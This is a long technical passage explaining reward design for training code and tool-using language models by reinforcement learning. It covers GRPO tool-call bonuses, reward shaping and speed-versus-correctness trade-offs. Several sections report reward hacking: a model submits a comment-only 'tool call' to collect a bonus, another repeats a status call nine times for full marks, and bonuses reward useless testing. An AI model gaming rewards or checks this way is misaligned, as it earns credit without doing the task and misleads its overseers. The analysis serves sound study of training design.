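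In this group, training makes four correct programs less likely, along with the reasoning that led to them. Over many groups, correct reasoning appears about equally often in tested and untested attempts, so its effect roughly cancels and the tool call is the consistent difference. Within a single group of eight, tested and untested attempts will also differ by chance, and the update reinforces those differences too. Among the eight failures, it likewise makes a wrong idea more likely if that idea happens to be more common in the tested attempts.

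Groups with a single result are common. If the model passes a share *p* of the time, all *G* attempts have the same result with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If a model solves a problem 2 per cent of the time, 72 per cent of groups of 16 attempts contain no pass. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied this formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, and found that 44 per cent of groups of eight would provide no training signal. Zheng and colleagues skip groups in which every advantage is zero. With the tiered reward, a group that would otherwise be skipped contributes to training if its attempts differ in tool use, but training then compares the attempts only on tool use.

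In a mixed group, the program's result also matters. Suppose that, of eight attempts, one runs a stress test and passes, three run a stress test and fail, and four fail without using a tool. The mean reward is −0.45.

| | Pass-or-fail, Dr.GRPO | Table, Dr.GRPO | Table, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed with a test (1 attempt) | +1.75 | +1.45 | +2.19 |
| Failed with a test (3 attempts) | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.38 |
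| Failed without a tool (4 attempts) | −0.25 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

A pass-or-fail reward discourages all seven wrong programs, but the reward table reinforces three of them, though less strongly than the correct one. This happens whenever the group's mean reward is below −0.2, because a failed attempt with a test then has an above-average reward.

A bonus of 0.01 would have almost no effect in this mixed group, even under GRPO. The two kinds of failure would get advantages of −0.37 and −0.38, because the one pass accounts for nearly all of the standard deviation. GRPO therefore magnifies a tiny bonus only when the group has no larger difference in reward, which happens mostly on problems that are far too hard or far too easy for the model.

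### What Dr.GRPO leaves out

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced Dr.GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* for reasons unrelated to tool bonuses. They derived the update directly from the goal of maximising expected reward and found that it does not include division by the standard deviation, a step that favours very easy and very hard problems.

They also removed a second division, by the number of tokens in each attempt. Because of this division, GRPO gives each token in an 8,000-token attempt a quarter of the weight it gives each token in a 2,000-token attempt. This favours short attempts among correct ones and penalises long attempts less among wrong ones. A stress test makes an attempt longer, so standard GRPO reinforces each token of a successful tested attempt less and discourages each token of a failed one less. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter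 model on mathematics problems, its wrong answers were much shorter with Dr.GRPO than with GRPO.

Dividing by the standard deviation also has a benefit, because it keeps more weight on problems the model rarely solves. Bay and Yearick show that with right-or-wrong rewards of 1 and 0, the strength of the update is proportional to the standard deviation σ under GRPO and to σ² under Dr.GRPO. A group with one pass in 16 has a σ of 0.24, compared with 0.5 for an evenly split group, so it gets about half the evenly split group's weight under GRPO but less than a quarter under Dr.GRPO. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial problems, performance on the hardest ones improved under GRPO but stalled under Dr.GRPO.

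So there is a reason to keep the division when the reward is a reliable pass or fail. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) similarly reports that removing the division improved results when rewards were fine-grained and noisy, but made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free. A testing bonus is noise-free in the sense that the software can detect with certainty whether the model called the tool. But most of the reward difference it creates is noise as a measure of whether the final program is correct, and GRPO magnifies that difference to full size when every attempt in a group fails.

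Zheng and colleagues used Dr.GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so their bonus of 0.8 was not rescaled during training. A developer who copies the table into software that does divide by it will get a different balance between testing and solving, and cannot restore the original balance on hard problems by lowering the bonus.

### A tool that the model never calls

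The Dr.GRPO update for an all-fail group can be written in one line. Let *s̄* be the average direction in which the weights would have to move to make an attempt of a given kind more likely. The update is then

$$b\,f(1-f)\,(\bar{s}_{\text{test}} - \bar{s}_{\text{no test}})$$

The expression *b f*(1 − *f*) has the same form as *q*(1 − *q*)Δ, which governs how fast a model learns to test, with *f* in place of *q* and the difference in reward, Δ, fixed at *b*. Under GRPO, it becomes √(*f*(1 − *f*)).

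Both are zero if *f* is zero. The update is a sum over the attempts the model made, so a reward for calling a tool has no effect in a group where no attempt called it. If all eight failed attempts had skipped the test, each would have received −1, the mean would have been −1, and every advantage would have been zero, even with a bonus of 80 instead of 0.8.

A model that runs a stress test in one of every 1,000 attempts does so at least once in only 1.6 per cent of groups of 16 attempts. GRPO would give such an attempt a large advantage, but only if one occurs in the group. Correct answers must also occur before GRPO can reinforce them, so Liu and colleagues checked before training whether their models could solve problems within eight attempts.

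Zheng and colleagues faced this problem in the previous stage because their starting model had never used a Python tool for programs that read standard input. They put a few worked examples of such calls in the prompt. A bonus can make occasional tool calls common, but the developer has to get the model to make its first calls some other way.

### Potential-based shaping

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that rewards can be added in a way that leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The proof covers a general model of decision-making in which, at each step, an agent in state *s* takes an action, moves to a new state *s′* and receives a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward, with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ is at most 1. For a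 language model, the state can be everything in the attempt so far, including the problem, the reasoning and the tool outputs.

The developer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to every state. For each move from *s* to *s′*, the agent then receives the additional reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The theorem states that a policy is optimal with this addition exactly when it is optimal without it.

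The proof rests on a cancellation. Over an attempt of *T* steps, the additional rewards sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero at the end, only −Φ(*s*₀) is left. The agent cannot influence this number, since *s*₀ is where it starts. The same holds from any later state *s*: whatever the agent does next, its total changes by −Φ(*s*), so the order of its options stays the same.

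*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any addition not derived from a potential can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless it only rescales the whole reward by a positive factor. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known failures of reward shaping to additions of the wrong form. In one case, a simulated cyclist got a reward for moving towards its goal but no penalty for moving away, and learned to ride in circles. With a potential, the added rewards over any round trip sum to zero if γ is 1.

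### Why a bonus for a tool call is different

Suppose a developer sets the potential at 0 until the model runs a stress test and at 0.8 afterward, with γ = 1. The model receives +0.8 when it runs the test. The potential has to return to 0 at the end of the attempt, so the model then loses 0.8, whether or not its program passes.

With *a* = 1, Zheng and colleagues' reward table is equivalent to giving the model 0.8 for the call and taking it back only if the program passes. A tested pass ends with a reward of +1 and a tested failure with −0.2. Because the total added reward then depends on what the model did, the cancellation in the proof fails.

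This can change which policy earns the most reward. Suppose a model passes 60 per cent of the time without tools but only 50 per cent of the time after a stress test, because the test uses up calls the model needed for debugging. With a pass-or-fail reward of +1 or −1, skipping the test earns 0.2 on average and running it earns 0. With the table, skipping the test earns at most 0.2 and running it earns 0.4, so the policy with the higher reward solves fewer problems.

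Giving the bonus only once per attempt doesn't solve this. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that making a milestone reward one-time stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly but can still change which attempts the agent prefers. Yi and Song (2026) prove in *HarnessMDP* that a bonus for an action such as checking can change the best policy. They therefore gave checking no reward of its own when they trained a small controller to decide when a language model should use a tool, check its work, revise it or submit it.

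Shaping that follows the theorem exactly, however, would have no effect in this kind of training. GRPO and Dr.GRPO, as Zheng and colleagues use them, give each attempt a single total reward. A potential changes the total of every attempt at the same problem by the same amount, −Φ(*s*₀), and subtracting the group's mean removes that change, so the advantages stay the same. Potential-based shaping can speed up learning only in methods that credit individual steps.

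Crediting individual steps makes normalisation a problem again. Wang's prediction reward was also a difference between successive scores, and its total over an attempt could not exceed the chosen coefficient. But the scores depended on the agent's own predictions as well as the state, a case the theorem doesn't cover. The software also divided by the spread across individual steps, so keeping the total small didn't prevent the problem.

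The theorem also concerns only the best policy, not how quickly training finds a good one. A bonus that distorts the final goal may still be useful for a while if the model would otherwise hardly ever test. Zheng and colleagues used theirs this way. They kept only the correct attempts from the stage with the bonus as examples for the next model, then trained that model with a pass-or-fail reward.

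## Fast programs against correct programs

A timing stress test focuses a model on slow programs, and on hard problems that focus reduces correctness. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) studied this tradeoff in *Extrapolative Weight Averaging Reveals Correctness-Efficiency Frontiers in Code RL*, the revised version of *Correctness vs Efficiency*. They looked at the pass-or-fail training that followed the stage with the testing bonus. Models under more pressure to write fast programs exceeded the time and memory limits less often but gave more wrong answers, and they solved about as many problems as before.

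### Six rewards that differ in the size of the tests

The team trained copies of one model on the same problems and changed only which hidden tests counted. The reward for a program *y* was

$$R_k(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ passes every test with an input shorter than } 10^k \text{ characters} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Five runs used *k* = 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a sixth run counted every test. With *k* = 2, only inputs under 100 characters count, so the quadratic program for counting inversions gets the full reward. When larger inputs also count, the program runs out of time on them and gets no reward.

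All the models then attempted the same LiveCodeBench problems, 123 of them hard, with every test counted. Full coverage should have an advantage here, because it rewards exactly what the benchmark measures. The team repeated the comparison in four settings:

| Setting | What the model can do | Training steps | Trade-off appears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, pure reasoning | write one answer | 8,000 | hard problems |
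| 32 billion, tool use | make up to 6 tool calls first | 8,000 | hard problems |
| 32 billion, agentic coding | work in a terminal for up to 72 turns | 4,000 | hard problems |
| 7 billion, pure reasoning | write one answer | 6,000 | medium and hard problems |

The tool-use runs all started from a model that had already learned to call python-stress, and none of them gave a reward bonus for calling it. The experiment therefore measures the effect of requiring programs to be fast, which a timing stress test also checks, but not the effect of rewarding the model for running the test.

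### Fewer slow programs, more wrong ones

On hard problems, wider coverage reduced resource-limit failures and increased correctness failures in all three settings at 32 billion parameters. Late in training, the six runs in each setting had nearly the same solve rate.

Resource-limit failures and correctness failures replace each other on the same problems. In pure reasoning, 43.7 per cent of the resource-limit failures under the narrowest coverage became correctness failures under full coverage. The six runs were still close together after 400 training steps. By step 3,600 they had spread out along a curve, in the order of their thresholds, and they later moved further apart.

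The larger model shows the trade-off only on hard problems, whereas the smaller one also shows it on medium ones. The trade-off seems to arise when a problem is near the limit of what the model can do, likely because the fast algorithm for such a problem is more complicated than the slow one, so the model makes more mistakes when it writes the fast one.

The labels could exaggerate the trade-off. Zheng and colleagues order the tests by input size and classify a program by the first one it fails. If training speeds up a slow program that also has a hidden bug, its label can change from too slow to incorrect, although the program is no less correct than before. The trade-off remained when the team allowed more running time and had a language model judge the programs.

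### What the models do after a failed test

Running tests doesn't remove the trade-off between speed and correctness. In tool use, pure reasoning and agentic coding, wider coverage led to fewer slow programs but more wrong ones. With ordinary pass-or-fail training, the tool-use model solved 34.6 per cent of hard problems and the pure-reasoning model 29.2 per cent, but the tool-use model had also trained on many correct examples of tool use, so the tools may not explain the whole difference.

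Two examples from the tool-use runs suggest why. In the first problem, horizontal bars fall through a grid until something blocks them, and the program must print where each one ends up. The narrow-coverage and full-coverage models both began with a fast method that handles each bar once, in reverse order. This method is wrong, as the public example showed. On its fifth tool call, the narrow-coverage model dropped this method and simulated the fall row by row. It solved the problem in all five attempts. The full-coverage model spent all six calls on versions of the fast method and submitted one that had already printed the wrong output for the public example. It failed in all five attempts.

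The second problem asks for the largest palindrome with *n* digits that is divisible by a given digit, where *n* can be as large as 100,000. Both models wrote programs that started at the largest palindrome and counted down, and both programs timed out after 60 seconds in a python-stress call. The narrow-coverage model submitted the slow program anyway. The full-coverage model switched to a method that keeps track of remainders, which took 0.56 seconds, and passed.

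So in both cases a test showed that the program was faulty, and the model's training affected what it tried next. Zheng and colleagues say the narrow-coverage model had used up its tool calls on the palindrome problem, but the attempt they print contains only three of the six calls. The full-coverage model solved that problem in one of its five attempts. These are only two selected problems, so they illustrate the pattern without establishing it.

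The falling bars also suggest that the benchmark's tests may be too small. The grid can have 200,000 rows and 200,000 columns. Simulating one full-width bar falling from top to bottom would take at least 40 billion steps, so the hidden tests probably include nothing like it. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* also finds that LiveCodeBench's tests are too small and run too quickly for reliable time limits. With larger tests, more of the narrow-coverage model's programs would fail, and full coverage might raise the solve rate after all.

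### Partial credit for the result

Zheng and colleagues also tried two rewards that give partial credit for passing some tests, with the 32-billion-parameter model in pure reasoning. The discrete version gives a sixth of a point for each of the six coverage levels that the program passes. A correct program that becomes too slow on inputs above 100,000 characters passes four levels and gets 4/6.

The continuous version uses the length *s*, in characters, of the smallest input on which the program fails. It gives 1 for passing everything, 0 if *s* is below 100, and in between

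$$\frac{\log_{10} s - 2}{4}$$

A program that first fails on an input of 10,000 characters gets 0.5, whether it ran out of time or printed a wrong answer.

Both versions ended up on the same trade-off curve as the pass-or-fail runs, the continuous one in a slightly worse position. To explain this, Zheng and colleagues point out that the discrete reward is exactly the average of the six pass-or-fail rewards. They then consider a simplified form of training with a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model writes program *y* with probability π₀(*y*), the best model under a reward *R* writes it with a probability proportional to

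$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

If *R* is the average of six rewards, this is the geometric mean of the six models that are each best for one reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Partial credit therefore blends those models and adds no new information. The team's actual training had no such penalty, and they present the calculation only as an intuition.

Suppose there are only two coverage levels and a reward of 1 triples a program's weight before rescaling.

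| | Fails small tests | Correct but slow | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Rewarded on small tests | 18% | 41% | 41% |
| Rewarded on all tests | 25% | 19% | 56% |
| Partial credit | 22% | 29% | 49% |

Partial credit does fall between the other two rewards. But full coverage raises the solve rate from 41 to 56 per cent in this calculation, while the solve rate hardly changed in the experiment. The argument can explain why partial credit stays near the other runs, but not why there is a trade-off.

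The weighting of the tests may still matter. In *Beyond Binary*, Longwen Wang, Yirui Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with several kinds of credit for passing some of the tests and measured how many Codeforces problems the model solved in up to four tries.

| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 31.6% |
| Share of tests passed | 29.4% |
| Tests passed, weighted towards hard ones | 37.6% |
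| The weighted credit plus a reward for passing everything | 40.4% |

Rewarding the plain share of tests passed did worse than rewarding pass-or-fail because most tests are easy. On 53 per cent of the training problems, more than 90 per cent of the tests were each passed by over 80 per cent of the model's programs, so a program could beat the group's average mainly by passing more easy tests. The successful version gives a test less weight if many others are about equally difficult, and more weight if few programs pass it. These rewards use the same test results but led to quite different solve rates. The comparison doesn't separate slow programs from wrong ones, so it doesn't show whether the better models improved on the trade-off between speed and correctness.

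### Whether the argument covers rewards for testing

The argument about partial credit holds only if the reward depends entirely on how the final program does on the hidden tests. A testing bonus breaks this condition because it can give different rewards to two attempts that submit the same program, which no average of the six coverage rewards can do.

In the simplified formula, a bonus *b* multiplies the probability of every attempt with a test by *e*^(*b*/β). The model then submits more of whatever it tends to write after seeing a test result. If those programs are both faster and more often correct, the bonus reduces both kinds of failure. If the test reports only the running time, the result helps the model improve only the speed, and the bonus may just shift it from slow, correct programs towards fast, wrong ones. A comparison stress test finds wrong answers, so it would shift the model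 in the opposite direction.

The argument therefore gives no reason to think that testing rewards must stay on the curve. But there is also no evidence that the python-stress bonus moved the model off it, because Zheng and colleagues did not train a matching model without the bonus.

The team tested whether information about failures helps. In a method they call online-fixing, the model tried again after each failed program, using a prompt that contained the program and statistics on its failures, including timeouts, but no hidden inputs. In a control run, the model got the same number of extra attempts but saw only the original problem. In pure reasoning, online-fixing raised the share of failed programs that the model could repair on hard problems from 14.2 to 17.9 per cent. It also reduced both kinds of failure, whereas the control reduced only resource-limit failures. But the solve rate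 on hard problems was 30.9 per cent with online-fixing and 30.8 per cent without, and across all difficulties it rose only from 61.2 to 62.6 per cent. The team calls this evidence exploratory, which seems right.

### Speed gains that cost little correctness

The trade-off is not a general law about fast code. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, by an overlapping team, rewards speed directly, by comparing a program's running time with those of human solutions to the same problem. These are its results for a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters:

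| Reward | Correct at any speed | Correct and in the faster half of human solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 46.9% | 20.6% |
| Credit for correctness plus credit for speed | 35.8% | 25.4% |
| Correctness and speed as separate tasks | 30.3% | 21.8% |
| Credit only if both correct and fast | 46.2% | 31.3% |

Adding the rewards for correctness and speed together gives fast but wrong programs some reward, which reduces correctness. Rewarding only programs that are both correct and fast avoids this. For the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model, this all-or-nothing reward raised the share of programs in the faster half from 30.7 per cent with standard training to 50.4 per cent, with correctness about level. *RLPF* (2026) reports a similar pattern. With a correctness-only reward, half the programs were correct, and about 63 per cent of those beat a speed baseline. With a reward for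 speed, correctness was similar, and about 85 per cent of the correct programs beat the baseline.

The reward for passing the full test suite is also all-or-nothing and requires programs to be both correct and fast enough, yet it produced the trade-off on hard LiveCodeBench problems. Problem difficulty probably accounts for much of the difference. Code World Model solves about half of the hard problems in the optimisation study, so it can often produce the faster of two correct programs. On LiveCodeBench, the all-or-nothing speed reward lowered correctness in all three models tested, by 2.5 to 3.6 percentage points, even with time limits removed. Each drop is within the uncertainty from the choice of test problems, but all three are in the same direction.

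### Moving along the curve without more training

A developer can also choose a point on the curve after training. Take the weights of a narrow-coverage model, θ_low, and a full-coverage model, θ_high, that started from the same model, and combine them number by number:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{low}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{high}}$$

If a weight is 0.10 in the first model and 0.12 in the second, interpolating with α = 0.5 gives 0.11. Extrapolating with α = 1.5 gives 0.13, which is higher than the weight in either model.

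Zheng and colleagues found that interpolated models fall on the same curve as the separately trained ones. Extrapolated models extend that curve. Raising α above 1 gives even fewer slow programs and even more wrong ones, and lowering it below 0 does the reverse. In the tool-use setting, the solve rate stays nearly flat from α = −0.5 to 1.5. Outside that range it drops, mostly because the model runs out of tokens before it submits a readable program. Extrapolated models followed the curve most closely in agentic coding and scattered more in pure reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model could not be extrapolated as far.

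The solve rate stays flat as α varies, but the set of problems the models solve changes considerably. Of the 123 hard problems, 58 were solvable only at some values of α, 30 at every value and 35 at none. Splitting 250 attempts per problem among five models from different points on the curve, including extrapolated ones, raised the chance of at least one correct program by 3.3 percentage points over the best single model (95 per cent interval 0.8 to 6.5).

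That gain depends on picking out the correct program. Extrapolation also adds wrong programs, so without a filter the mixed group can do worse than the best single model when only a few submissions are allowed. When the team first discarded programs that failed the public examples, the mixed group was about two points ahead even with a single submission.

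## Small bonuses for using any tool and penalties for using too few

Some developers reward tool use in general instead of a particular kind of test. Zheng and colleagues partly did this by giving +0.5 to a correct program when the model had used only ordinary tools. Other teams give a much smaller reward for each call, or deduct a little when the model stops too early or calls a tool incorrectly. These rules are easy to automate because software can count calls, but the count doesn't show whether a call tested anything.

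### Smaller losses for wrong answers

PSRL, a reinforcement learning framework from a team at Peking University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, includes an example based on *ReTool*, in which a model solves hard mathematics problems with the help of Python. A correct answer earns +1. A wrong answer costs 1, but the loss shrinks in proportion to the number of turns, *n*, and can't fall below 0.6:

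$$R_{\text{wrong}} = \min(-0.6,\; -1 + c\,n)$$

Here *c* is the bonus per turn. According to the notes to PSRL's *ReTool* example, the bonus encourages the model to use Python even when it is heading for a wrong answer.

Correct answers earn the same reward with or without Python, so the bonus has no effect on problems that the model always solves. If the calls don't change the answer and the model passes a fraction *p* of the time, the full bonus adds 0.4(1 − *p*) to the expected reward. That is half of what a useless stress test earns under Zheng and colleagues' table with *a* = 1. The bonus can still offset worse results, since a model that passes 50 per cent of the time without Python could drop to 37.5 per cent with it and receive the same average reward.

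The original *ReTool* model received no bonus for using tools. It received +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, because its developers wanted to limit reward hacking (earning reward without serving its purpose) and encourage varied approaches. During reinforcement learning, the model still used code in more of its answers, wrote longer programs and ran them earlier. Like the models in R1-Code-Interpreter, it had first learned from worked examples containing code.

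CANN's *基于verl-retool的agent样例*, a Chinese-language training example for Huawei's Ascend chips, also changes the reward to encourage tool calls. CANN trained a model with 4 billion parameters on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. Over 130 steps of reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 29 to 57 per cent, and the average number of messages per problem fell from 7.0 to 5.4. If each tool call adds two messages, a request and a result, the model went from about 2.5 calls per problem to 1.7, even though the reward encouraged calls. CANN did not train a comparison model without the bonus, so we can't tell whether the bonus improved accuracy or slowed the decline in calls.

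ByteDance's (2025) recipe for training code models gives a far smaller bonus than PSRL, by default 0.005 per tool call for at most four calls, or 0.02 in total. That is small next to a reward of 1, but GRPO would magnify it in any group whose attempts otherwise receive the same reward.

Failed attempts can also earn reward for progress instead of activity. KwaiKAT's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent that repairs real software projects. A failed repair earns partial credit for the tests it passes and for finding the right files. KwaiKAT measures the file search with an F₂ score,

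$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

where *P* is the share of retrieved files that are relevant and *R* is the share of relevant files that the agent retrieved. If two files are relevant, an agent that retrieves ten files including both scores 0.56. So does an agent that retrieves only one of the two and nothing else. Opening more files therefore doesn't automatically earn more, unlike taking more turns under PSRL's rule.

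### Penalties for stopping early and for failed calls

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models trained on software repair, command-line tasks and mathematics with a code tool. After each attempt, software runs a series of checks, and the first check the attempt fails determines the reward.

| Check, in order | Reward for failing it |
|---|---|
| Tool calls and messages have the correct format | −0.1 |
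| The agent made at least the minimum number of tool calls | −0.1 |
| The agent finished within the limits on time and steps | 0 |
| The result passes the task's own tests | 0 |

An attempt that passes every check earns a reward of 1. Poolside tuned the minimum number of tool calls so that agents wouldn't give up before verifying their solutions, but it doesn't publish the number.

The order of the checks makes the penalty for stopping early larger than it looks. A correct repair with one call too few gets −0.1 instead of 1, a loss of 1.1, whereas a wrong repair loses only 0.1. Under PSRL's rule, by contrast, tool use affects the reward only when the answer is wrong. Poolside's agents gain nothing from further calls once they reach the minimum. However, any call counts towards the minimum, so an agent could reach it by listing and reading files without running a test.

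Poolside compares each attempt with the length-weighted average of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation. In a group of eight equally long failures, four of which stopped too early, the advantages are +0.057 and −0.057. If one attempt passes and the other seven fail after reaching the minimum, the passing attempt gets +1. The penalty therefore stays small relative to the reward for solving a task. Poolside also removed tasks that the starting model always or never solved, so fewer groups consist entirely of failures.

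The penalty probably keeps agents from losing the habit of using tools. They did not need it to discover tools, because about 85 per cent of the text in the preceding supervised stage came from agents working on coding tasks. Poolside reports no run without the penalty, so its effect is unknown.

Poolside also deducts 0.05 when a tool call produces an error, but only from the tokens of the step that made the call. If a 200-token step fails in a 20,000-token attempt, the other 19,800 tokens are unaffected. Poolside wants to discourage long chains of malformed calls without penalizing the whole attempt for each one.

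Penalizing every failed tool call would discourage the tests that find faults, because Python reports an error when a test makes a program crash. KwaiKAT avoids this problem by limiting its penalty for failed calls to those with missing or incorrect parameters. Its other scores for tool calls also concern form, and they lower the reward when the agent places a call inside its private reasoning, repeats a tool within one turn or makes too many calls in parallel. None of these rules sets a minimum number of calls, and KwaiKAT does not report their weights.

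Errors can also come from the training system. KwaiKAT found that about 16 per cent of early attempts had at least one failure caused by the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent's code runs. Its engineers reduced the rate of such errors to below 2 per cent. Before then, a general penalty for errors would have punished the model for some faults it hadn't caused.

### Missing regression tests and skipped checks

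KwaiKAT's staff also read sampled attempts and concluded that many problems came from how the agents worked as well as from their edits. Agents ran tests without checking that the command was right, scanned large files blindly and skipped regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken features that used to work. Counting tool calls would not catch this last problem, because an agent can make dozens of calls without running regression tests.

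KwaiKAT therefore trained a second language model to judge whole attempts. Its criteria include several faults in testing:

| Fault | When the judge should report it |
|---|---|
| No attempt to reproduce the bug | The agent edits the code without first running a test or debugging step |
| No custom check | The agent never runs a check of the failure described in the task |
| Existing tests not run | The project has relevant tests, but the agent doesn't run them after the fix |
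| No broader regression tests | The agent tests only the part it changed |
| Invalid broader tests | The agent tries to run broader tests, but the command fails and provides no evidence |

The last criterion distinguishes running a test from only trying to run one. The rule about existing tests doesn't apply if the project has none, so the agent isn't penalised for skipping a step it couldn't take.

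An untrained judge did not follow these criteria reliably, so KwaiKAT trained the judge on attempts in which people had marked the faults. Its reward was the share of those faults it found, minus a penalty for each fault it reported wrongly. According to KwaiKAT, this reduced errors from keyword matching. A judge that looks only for keywords might accept the word "pytest" (a Python testing tool) as proof of a test.

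KwaiKAT reports that its rule-based rewards raised the pass rate on repair tasks and shortened attempts, but it gives no figures for this and no comparison with training without the judge. The final model solved 65.2 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro, a software repair benchmark, but the rewards were one of many parts of its long training.

A narrower task makes it possible to reward checks with simple rules. Vissa, Mane and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, trained small models on simulated versions of Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which stores shared documents. The agent should read the existing record, make the requested change and, optionally, read the result to confirm it. In the most complex exercise, it has to create both a Jira task and a Confluence page:

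| Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each of nine correct fields | +0.10 |
| Reading first, writing correctly and reading afterward | +0.05 per step, for each product |
| Completing both changes | +0.15 |
| Each missing or invalid change | −0.25 |
| Each duplicate change or invented tool name | −0.15 |
| Each call after the sixth | −0.05 |

The total can't go below 0 or above 1. The agent gets the reading bonuses only if it also makes a usable change. In an early attempt, the model read both records and stopped, which earned 0.

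The total reward is capped at 1, but nine correct fields and the completion bonus already add up to 1.05, so a model that fills in everything correctly can earn the maximum without reading anything. In the successful attempt that Vissa and colleagues print, the trained model reads both records, makes both changes, and earns 1 without reading the results. The reward for the final check adds nothing to the total once the model gets everything else right.

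Training raised the average reward from 0.35 to 1.00 for creating Confluence pages and from 0.92 to 1.00 for the combined exercise. These are training rewards, measured on each exercise's 6 to 12 training prompts, so they show that the model learned to satisfy the rules, but not that it would check its work on new tasks.

Another exercise, changing the status of a Jira task, used a cruder rule that gave 0.25 for each tool call, up to a total of 1, with no penalty for excess calls. The 4-billion-parameter model got full marks before any training. In one attempt, it called the same status-changing tool nine times and still earned 1. Vissa and colleagues kept the exercise as a warning and excluded it from their main claims.

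### Choosing which correct attempts to learn from

A developer can encourage better tool use without changing the reward. *rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with Python, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under ordinary GRPO, many correct attempts still contained faulty tool calls. The error rate for calls in correct attempts levelled off at around 10 per cent for this model and around 15 per cent for a larger one. Training reinforced these faulty calls because the attempts containing them ended in correct answers.

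The team's remedy was to generate 32 attempts per problem and train on 16. From the wrong attempts, the software picks half at random, to preserve a variety of mistakes. From the correct ones, it also picks half, but prefers attempts with few tool errors and clean formatting. Each correct attempt gets an error score:

$$p_{\text{err}} = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if it made no tool calls} \\ \dfrac{\text{failed calls}}{\text{all calls}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

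A second score, for formatting, penalises missing or repeated answer markers. An attempt's chance of selection is inversely proportional to the sum of the two scores. If neither has a formatting penalty, an attempt in which a quarter of the tool calls failed therefore has twice the weight of an attempt with no calls.

Suppose 12 of the 32 attempts are correct. The software keeps 6 correct and 10 wrong ones, so the share of correct answers is still 37.5 per cent and the advantages are the same as without the filter. The filter changes only which correct attempts the model learns from. It can't make a wrong answer look better than average, as a bonus for failed attempts can. If all 32 attempts fail, the filter provides no signal, so it can't start tool use on problems the model never solves.

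Shang and colleagues rejected rewards for individual steps and penalties for tool errors because both need careful tuning and encourage reward hacking. They also argued that penalizing tool errors can discourage exploration early in training, when the model still makes many mistakes.

Even their filter lowered the model's scores when they added a rule against repetition. The rule made correct attempts less likely to be selected if they contained repeated strings of words. Some of these repeats were similar tool calls with different inputs, which the model was using to verify its answer. A stress test also makes similar calls with different inputs. KwaiKAT's penalty for repeating a tool within one turn carries a similar risk, although the agent can still repeat a call in a later turn.

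Over 300 training steps, the filtered model was more accurate on AIME problems than one trained with ordinary GRPO and the same tool, and its answers were shorter. Its tool errors also kept falling instead of levelling off. Filtering requires twice as many attempts per problem. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of avoiding errors from the effects of cleaner formatting and of preferring attempts with tool calls.

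### Code made only of comments

A tool call can count as successful without doing anything. In *CodeDance*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about images by writing Python code, for example to enlarge part of a picture. They tried a reward, modelled on an earlier system called DeepEyes, that gives a bonus for every successful tool call if the final answer is correct. In one attempt, the model correctly answered 5, but its code was only a comment stating that no code was necessary because the answer was visible in the image. Python ignores comments, so the code ran without error and the log recorded a tool success rate of 100 per cent.

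The model earned the bonus only if its answer was correct, but it could still earn it with an empty tool call because it could answer the question by looking. Requiring a correct answer prevents bonuses for wrong answers, but not for empty calls on easy problems.

Song and colleagues compared several rewards across seven benchmarks. With rewards for correct answers and formatting alone, average accuracy was 66.8 per cent and the model took 1.42 turns per question. Adding the bonus for every successful call raised the number of turns to 2.26 but lowered accuracy to 65.6 per cent. The drop is small and the team gives no margin of error, but the extra turns did not improve average accuracy.

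Their own bonus depends on how difficult the question is for the current model. If μ is the share of correct answers in the group, the bonus for a correct attempt is

$$\left(\frac{1}{1 + e^{-4(0.5 - \mu)}} - 0.2\right) \times \frac{\text{successful calls}}{\text{all calls}}$$

and a wrong attempt gets half as much. If half of the group answers correctly and every call runs, the bonus is 0.30 for a correct attempt and 0.15 for a wrong one. It reaches zero when about 85 per cent of the group is correct, and when everyone is correct it becomes a penalty of 0.08. Because the formula uses the share of successful calls, adding more of them doesn't increase the bonus.

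This reward, together with a penalty of 0.5 for code that fails to run, brought accuracy to 68.1 per cent. Without the penalty, accuracy was 67.5 per cent and the share of code that ran fell from 99 to 91 per cent. When the team removed the 0.2 from the formula, so that the bonus never became negative, the model made substantially more calls with similar accuracy. Subtracting 0.2 therefore discouraged unnecessary calls on easy questions. A snippet containing only a comment would still count as a success on a hard question.

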